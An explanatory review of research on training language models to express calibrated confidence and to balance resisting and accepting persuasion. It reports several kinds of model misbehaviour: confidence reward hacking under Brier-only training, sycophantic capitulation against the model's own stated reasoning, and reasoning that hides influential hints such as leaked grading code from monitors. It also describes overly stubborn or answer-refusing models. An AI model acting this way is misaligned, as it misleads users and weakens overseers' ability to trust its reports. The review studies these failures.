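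Suppose the joint-first outcomes score 2, the third 1 and the last 0, and a model has probability *p* of being right. Sounding sure scores 2*p* on average, and sounding unsure scores *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, so the model should sound sure whenever *p* is above two thirds. It gains nothing by sounding surer at 0.99 than at 0.7, as long as the listener accepts both answers. A hesitant answer that is certain to be wrong scores 2, while an honest attempt with an even chance of being right averages at most 1.5. The paper gives only the order of the outcomes, but any numbers in that order would have the same flaw.

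The trained models don't seem to have exploited it. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 59% before training and 60% after. Training was short and used only the model's own attempts at each question, which probably gave it little opportunity to produce deliberately bad answers.

### How listeners responded

The main measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Confidence here is the probability that the listener accepts the answer. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts. The researchers tested three base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. They also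 trained a version of each on correctness alone, using pairs in which the right answer is preferred to the wrong one whether or not the listener accepts it.

| Speaker | Training | AUROC | Calibration error | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
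| Llama3-8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 13.2% |
| | Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 9.6% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 35.4% |
| Llama3-70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 12.9% |
| | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 12.2% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 32.8% |

Before training, the listener could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. LACIE raised AUROC by 20.7 points on average and precision by 18, and lowered calibration error by 7.8. Its AUROC was also an average of 13.3 points higher than with training on correctness alone, so modelling the listener helped.

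A method that requires no training came closer than these averages suggest. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues published a prompt that has a model state its confidence as a number. Using that number directly with Llama3-70B gave a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.97 and a calibration error of 0.09. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that the prompt tends to produce scores near 0% or 100%, which can make the calibration error artificially low when a model is usually right. LACIE was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.69 for the prompt. Still, someone who mostly wanted answers from Llama3-70B, the largest model, would have done better with the prompt.

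The training carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model rated 27% of untrained Mistral-7B's answers truthful, 39% after training on correctness alone, and 55% after LACIE. Declining to answer avoids saying anything false, but it can explain only part of the 28-point gain over the untrained model. The informativeness judge generally gives "I don't know" a zero, and informativeness fell by only 9 points.

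The researchers also tested Mistral-7B's answers on people. They recruited five annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and described the task to them as a trivia game with a teammate. Each of the 100 questions had one answer from the untrained model and one from the LACIE-trained model. The untrained model had answered half of the questions correctly. After the researchers dropped the answers that annotators already knew, 79 from the untrained model and 78 from the LACIE-trained model remained.

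| Annotators' decisions | Untrained | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a wrong answer or non-answer | 10 | 24 |

Annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, a statistically significant drop, and almost as many right answers as before. This is the paper's most important result, because the method could easily have taught the speaker quirks that only Mistral-7B responds to. But the study is small, and some of the rejections were probably easy because the model had said "I don't know". The instructions also told annotators that accepting a wrong answer was worse than rejecting a right one. And because the study didn't include the model trained on correctness alone, it can't show how much of the improvement came from modelling the listener.

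A manual reading of 100 outputs helps explain the effect. After training, the model hedged more and gave fewer details when it was wrong, and gave slightly more details when it was right. It could also be rude when confident. Asked in what month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." LACIE also does nothing to stop the invented backstories when they accompany right answers, so a model can do well by this training and still break the maxim of truthfulness that inspired it.

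### The cost in unanswered questions

After LACIE training, base Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 0.8%, and recall fell from 0.76 to 0.55. None of the training pairs contained an abstention, so the model must have generalised from hedged answers. It was fairly good at selecting which questions to decline, since the untrained model got 33% of them right, compared with 62% of the others. Per 1,000 questions, it lost about 84 right answers and avoided about 168 wrong ones. The trade-off was worse for Llama3-70B, whose untrained version got 47% of the declined questions right.

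Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Mistral-7B's accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%, but accuracy scores don't account for that harm. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, such scores reward a model for guessing when it should admit that it doesn't know. The drawback was much smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama models. After LACIE, they abstained on 8% of questions (8B) and 5% (70B), with recall of 0.83 and 0.87, though their AUROC also rose less than that of the base versions.

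Another weakness is that the same Mistral-7B listener produced the training data and scored the main tests. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B with Llama3-8B as the listener, its AUROC reached 0.65 instead of 0.74, although calibration error fell to 0.06. The placeholder and the exclusion of informed annotators also limit the findings to listeners who have no idea of the answer. Many people who consult a chatbot know something about the subject and would weigh the content of an answer along with its tone.

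### Correcting for suggestibility

At UT Austin, Stengel-Eskin returned to overconfidence with a method that needs no training. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that models are suggestible, meaning that a claim's presence in the prompt raises a model's confidence in it when the model has little information about the subject. A model with no information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to his having been born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. At most one year can be right, so the two figures should add up to no more than 100%.

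Their method, DINCo, has the model generate alternative answers, called distractors, and state its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer *c*₀ by the total:

$$f_{\text{adjusted}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0)+\sum_{c} w_c\, f(c)\right)}$$

With only the two birth years, 0.6 becomes 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If the model also gave 0.4 to each of two further years, the confidence would fall to 0.6/2 = 0.3. The weights *w* come from a separate model that checks whether claims contradict or repeat one another, so that two wordings of the same distractor don't count twice. If the total is below 1, DINCo keeps the original confidence. It then averages the adjusted figure with self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree with the original.

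Wang and Stengel-Eskin cite the coherence norms of Hofweber and colleagues as a reason not to take incoherent confidence at face value. Their work also exposes a problem with the Minimal Assent Connection, which Hofweber and colleagues use to define credence. Most of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests measure confidence with what amounts to its yes-or-no form. If models are suggestible, asking whether *p* is true changes the credence that the question is meant to measure.

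The evidence for suggestibility is indirect. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence in competing answers was higher on average when its own answer was wrong. This fits the hypothesis if wrong answers indicate ignorance, but it doesn't show that mentioning a claim caused the extra confidence. For many wrong answers, the total was also close to zero.

On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, DINCo reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.547 to 0.089 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79. Averaged over models, DINCo's calibration error was lower than the best competing method's by 0.099 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, DINCo was better calibrated with ten calls to the model than self-consistency was with 100. But DINCo depends on access to token probabilities. Without them, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.61, compared with 0.75 for plain self-consistency.

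### Rewarding an accurate number

Several newer training methods reward a model for accurately stating its confidence as a number, without using a listener. They use proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which give the best expected score to a model that states its true chance of being right.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reduce the average squared error of the confidence percentages it might state, weighted by the probability it gives to each. If a model answers wrongly and would state 90% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.3, its loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5², or about 0.64. Training lowers this loss by shifting probability towards smaller percentages. Li, Wu and colleagues also retrained LACIE on the same data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average calibration error over five datasets was 0.28 without training, 0.24 with LACIE and 0.11 with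 ConfTuner. ConfTuner needed 2,000 responses and four minutes of training, while LACIE needed 100,000 responses and 26 minutes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LACIE because it scores stated percentages, while LACIE trains everything a listener might notice. Li and colleagues also object that LACIE relies on a model's inaccurate judgement of which responses sound confident. But LACIE is meant to calibrate the listener's impression, so the objection depends on how well Mistral-7B's impressions match people's. Their stronger evidence against LACIE is that when they asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, the LACIE-trained Llama model had an AUROC of 0.51, worse than the untrained model's 0.57.

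In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a model that states its confidence *q* in each answer. The reward is log *q* if the answer is right and log(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. On TriviaQA they report a calibration error of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.12 and 0.72 for LACIE. These results are not directly comparable, because they took the LACIE figures from the original paper, which used the listener's confidence rather than a number stated by the speaker. The method transferred better to medical exam questions, where calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, than to commonsense questions, where it stayed at about 0.29.

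A proper scoring rule used alone has the same flaw as LACIE's ranking. If a model states its true chance *p* of being right, its expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by giving a useless answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they trained a small Qwen model on the Brier score or the logarithmic rule alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model write its answer first and then training only the confidence.

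Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this problem by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right and honestly reports *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*. On a version of the HotpotQA reading test with some of the evidence removed, the model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone, and almost the same accuracy (62% against 63%). On unfamiliar datasets, its calibration error rose to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone.

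If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues saw this in an experiment, where accuracy on the hardest questions was 21% with a reward for correctness alone, 20% when correctness and the penalty counted equally, and under 10% with the doubled penalty.

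*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) criticises both LACIE and ConfTuner for training stated confidence, because a model can give the same answer several times with a different confidence each time. It proposes training the spread of the model's answers instead. For confidence expressed in words, Liu and Cohan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that models rank phrases such as "it is likely" in a fairly consistent order, but the level of confidence each phrase reflects can change with the subject.

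Training a model to state its confidence as a number also somewhat improves how it expresses uncertainty in words. Li and colleagues asked their trained model to express uncertainty in ordinary language and had GPT-4o estimate the confidence it conveyed. Calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.11 when the trained model stated a percentage. But GPT-4o is a simulated listener, and LACIE is the only one of these methods that has been tested with human listeners.

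## Training a model to know when to change its mind

LACIE trains the model that speaks. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) turned to the model that listens, which must decide whether to keep its answer when someone disagrees. Earlier researchers had shown that chatbots give in too easily and will often drop a correct answer when a user just asks "Are you sure?" But training a model only to resist persuasion makes it stubborn and unable to benefit from corrections, while training it only to accept persuasion makes it gullible.

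Persuasion-balanced training (PBT) therefore uses examples of both negative persuasion, which would lead the model to abandon a right answer, and positive persuasion, which would correct a wrong one.

### Scoring a debate as a tree

The training data come from debates between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about TriviaQA questions. Each model first answers alone, because otherwise the second to answer tends to copy the first. They then alternate between persuading and being persuaded. The persuader has three prompts, which tell it to use logic, emotion or a claim to expertise. The model being persuaded has two, which tell it either to always disagree or to defer to its partner as the greater expert. The model writes a separate reply for each of its prompts, so the debate branches into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

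Each reply scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, plus the scores of the replies that follow it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{children}(y)} s(y')$$

In an invented example, two agents are asked for the capital of Australia. Agent A answers Canberra and agent B answers Sydney. A then writes two alternative replies, and B writes two responses to each reply that continues the argument.

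| A's reply | Own score | B's responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it's Canberra." | 1 | "All right, Canberra" (1); "It's Sydney" (0) | 2 |
| "You're right, it's Sydney." | 0 | None, because they agree | 0 |

The two replies become a preference pair for DPO, which here trains A to resist. Swapping the opening answers, so that A starts with Sydney and B with Canberra, gives an example of accepting. A's reply "You're right, it's Canberra" now scores 1 and ends the branch. "No, it's Sydney" scores 0, and if B gives in both times, that branch's total stays at 0 and the concession becomes the preferred reply.

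But suppose B repeats "Canberra" both times. The stubborn reply then scores 2 points, more than the correct concession. Agreement ends a branch, and the formula adds scores without averaging them, so a wrong reply can gain points by prolonging the conversation with a well-informed partner. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues don't discuss this case. It can't have dominated the data, because the trained models did learn to accept corrections, but some pairs may have trained them to resist correction.

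The researchers kept only pairs whose answers really differed. Examples of resisting were more common, so they dropped some to balance the two kinds. This left 3,554 training examples. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies before applying DPO. They also used the same small-model debates to train Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly ten times the size of the debaters.

### Results of balanced training

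The main comparison puts four versions of Llama-3.1-70B through three tests. In the first, on misinformation, an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds. In the second, the model answers 1,000 trivia questions and hears "I don't think so. Are you sure?" after each answer. The third uses a set of dialogues, half of which put pressure on a right answer while the other half offer a correction to a wrong one.

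| Llama-3.1-70B | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before → after challenge | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| PBT | 22.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

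Resist-only training beats PBT on misinformation, so a developer who ran only that test would choose a model that rejects most corrections. Resist-only training also had other problems. The resulting model kept right answers less often than the untrained model did, and some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. The comparison is cleaner on Mistral-7B, where the resist-only version kept 65% of right answers and accepted 22% of corrections, while the PBT version kept 53% and accepted 59%. The untrained model kept 25% and accepted 66%, so PBT made it much more resistant and only slightly less open to correction.

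PBT also had an advantage on the balanced set, which came from the same kind of debates as its training data. On misinformation drawn from TruthfulQA, PBT increased the share of false claims that the two smaller models adopted, from 31% to 55% for Mistral-7B and from 33% to 45% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers then had Llama-3.1-70B debate with an untrained 8B partner. Without PBT, the team's accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first. Both models had already answered alone, so the first to speak in the discussion was the first to read the other's answer, and it tended to move towards that answer. Accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower when the stronger model started. That gap was 82% of the difference between the two models' solo scores. PBT reduced it to 18% of that difference and raised average team accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

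On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning, PBT cut the gap between the two orders from 5.3 points to 0.8. The better order reached 78.5% with or without PBT, so training improved only the worse order, which still helps someone who doesn't know which model is stronger. But the stronger model didn't necessarily win by arguing well. In 11 of 20 debates that the researchers read, the PBT model relied on some form of repetition, and both models made claims such as "I am 100% confident".

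### What makes the model switch

To find out how a PBT model decides, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took cases in which Llama-3.1-8B either kept its answer or adopted its partner's, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which it would do. The inputs were the model's probabilities for the two answers, the spread of its answers over 20 samples, whether the partner's answer was right, and how confident each speaker sounded, measured with LACIE's listener method.

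The regression predicted 96.4% of the decisions, and 95.9% with only the two probabilities as inputs. No other input was statistically significant. The model switches when it assigns a high probability to the rival answer and a low one to its own. A confident tone makes no detectable difference, which is encouraging because it suggests the model resists bluffing. The model's reliance on its own probabilities also explains how training on debates between weak models can help a strong one, since the debates only need to teach the 70B model to use the knowledge it already has.

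The researchers don't say whether they measured the probabilities before or after the model read its partner's argument. If they measured them after, the result is close to circular, because a model's probabilities for two answers naturally predict which one it gives.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring each model's probabilities before showing it any proposed answer. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, none of them trained with PBT, proposals were more persuasive when the model had already assigned them a high probability. Models also adopted their own typical mistakes more readily than mistakes typical of other sources. One debater can therefore easily talk another into a misconception they share. This could also explain PBT's poor results on TruthfulQA, whose false answers are chosen to sound plausible.

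To decide whether to change its mind, a model needs to consider how reliable the source is as well as its own probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, it should multiply its prior odds that a claim is true by how much more likely the source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the first of two possible answers, so its odds are 9 to 1. A source that is right 95% of the time then asserts the second. This favours the second answer by 19 to 1, so the combined odds are 19 to 9 and the model should switch, with a credence of about 0.68. If the source is right only half the time, the model should stay at 90%. A model that looks only at its own probabilities keeps the first answer in both cases. Reliable sources therefore can't correct its confident mistakes, and unreliable ones can easily persuade it of falsehoods it finds plausible.

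PBT's training data gave the model little chance to learn better, because its partner was an anonymous chatbot with no track record. Requests to edit a belief lack the same context. The scoring also rewards the model for accepting a correct answer even if the partner gave no reason for it.

Models without PBT often have the opposite fault. Kawada and Kellis estimate the weight a model gives its prior odds, which would be 1 for a Bayesian agent. In arithmetic problems, the weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, prior odds of 9 to 1 count as only 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that released open models gave up 6% to 52% of even their most firmly held correct answers when asked "Are you sure?"

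Models can also adopt answers they are able to recognize as wrong. On logic problems, Kawada and Kellis's models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

### Later tests of the same balance

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on PBT. Its test, DuET-PD, puts a model through three rounds of persuasion on multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge and safety. The persuader argues for a wrong answer if the model starts out right, and for the right answer if it starts out wrong. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its right answers and accepted 85% of corrections, while Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97% and accepted 99%. For the open models, repeating the answer worked about as well as giving evidence for it.

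They then trained Llama-3.1-8B either only to resist or, as in PBT, on a mixture:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Resist-only | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Balanced training works well on safety questions but much less well on knowledge questions. This fits the analysis of switching. Misleading and corrective appeals both begin by stating what "the correct answer" is, so the model has to tell them apart largely by its knowledge of the subject. After balanced training, it answered 89% of the safety questions correctly before any persuasion but only 38% of the knowledge questions, and it can't reliably reject false claims about subjects it doesn't understand.

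A fairer test of reasonable updating would give the model reasons to change its answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, challenge right answers with bare disagreement and wrong answers with a reference note containing evidence. They tested four open models on four datasets. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure, on a fact-checking dataset, it gave in 33 points less often but also used the evidence about 50 points less often. Training on both goals together helped, but it did not improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Mixing the two kinds of example, as PBT does, therefore does not guarantee balance.

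The same coupling appears in commercial models from 2026. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers that conflicted with their own. The suggestion was right for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% from users and 98% from trustworthy sources. Opus looks better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user's views, but it also ignored most well-supported corrections. Prompts that told models to resist users also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

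Shapira and colleagues also traced the link inside two small open models. When they zeroed 1,000 of the models' billions of weights, ones that supported giving in to users, the models accepted fewer corrections from users but also fewer from experts and reference works. They argue that researchers should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, PBT's scoring rewards some lucky guesses. The commercial models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, a sensitivity that PBT leaves out.

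Part of the apparent conflict between resisting and accepting may come from tests that cut models off. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models without giving a reason and varied how much they could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers abandoned, the change in accuracy is

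$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

so a challenge helps when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For the longer replies, with unrounded rates, that threshold is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, and being challenged raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues capped most replies at 80 tokens, so their models had little room to work out whether a challenge was justified. PBT's steady score under "Are you sure?" is much better than a collapse, but a model with time to think might do better still by using the question as a reason to check.

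More conversation doesn't always help, though. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. On questions with a false premise, the four commercial models tested had endorsed the premise in 25% to 51% of conversations by turn 5, and in 65% to 97% by turn 25. GPT-5.6 Terra resisted best and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst. These figures include a few cases where the model was wrong from the start. SPINE tests only resistance, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.

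### Whether a model admits what changed its answer

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model has changed its belief or is only saying that it agrees with its partner. Some models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers a way to check. Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of these turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing with the user would be a lie, and then agreed.

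A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Hase and first author Yanda Chen studied this problem with colleagues in an Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. In one hint, a simple form of persuasion, the user suggested an answer. The others were an answer the model had supposedly already given, a black square marking the right option in a series of examples, an answer key in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

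When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it. They corrected the rate for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have seen no sign that the hint mattered.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a later replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, qualifies these numbers. It repeated the test on 30 models, including several from 2026. All of them followed some wrong hints, although Anthropic's documentation had described recent Claude models as hardly using hints. Every model was more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 points. Part of that difference comes from the method. Researchers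 can test a correct hint only on a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes solve such questions without the hint on a second attempt. The test then counts the model as hiding a hint it didn't need. Without the questions that models sometimes got right unaided, the median difference was 19 points.

The replication could not reproduce the Anthropic study's results for DeepSeek-R1, which followed wrong hints far less often than reported. The measured honesty of its reasoning also depended on which model judged it. Claude 3 Opus gave a figure close to the published one, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same reasoning as much more honest, so the rates of 25% and 39% partly reflect the choice of judge. Among the newest models, the GPT-5.6 family followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning,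 which may omit hints that the full text includes.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR asks the more practical question of whether written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it doesn't record every influence. METR's experiments suggest that it might. In cases of persuasion, a monitor can catch lip service when a model writes down the right answer and then tells the user something else, but reasoning that never mentions the user's opinion doesn't show that the opinion had no effect.
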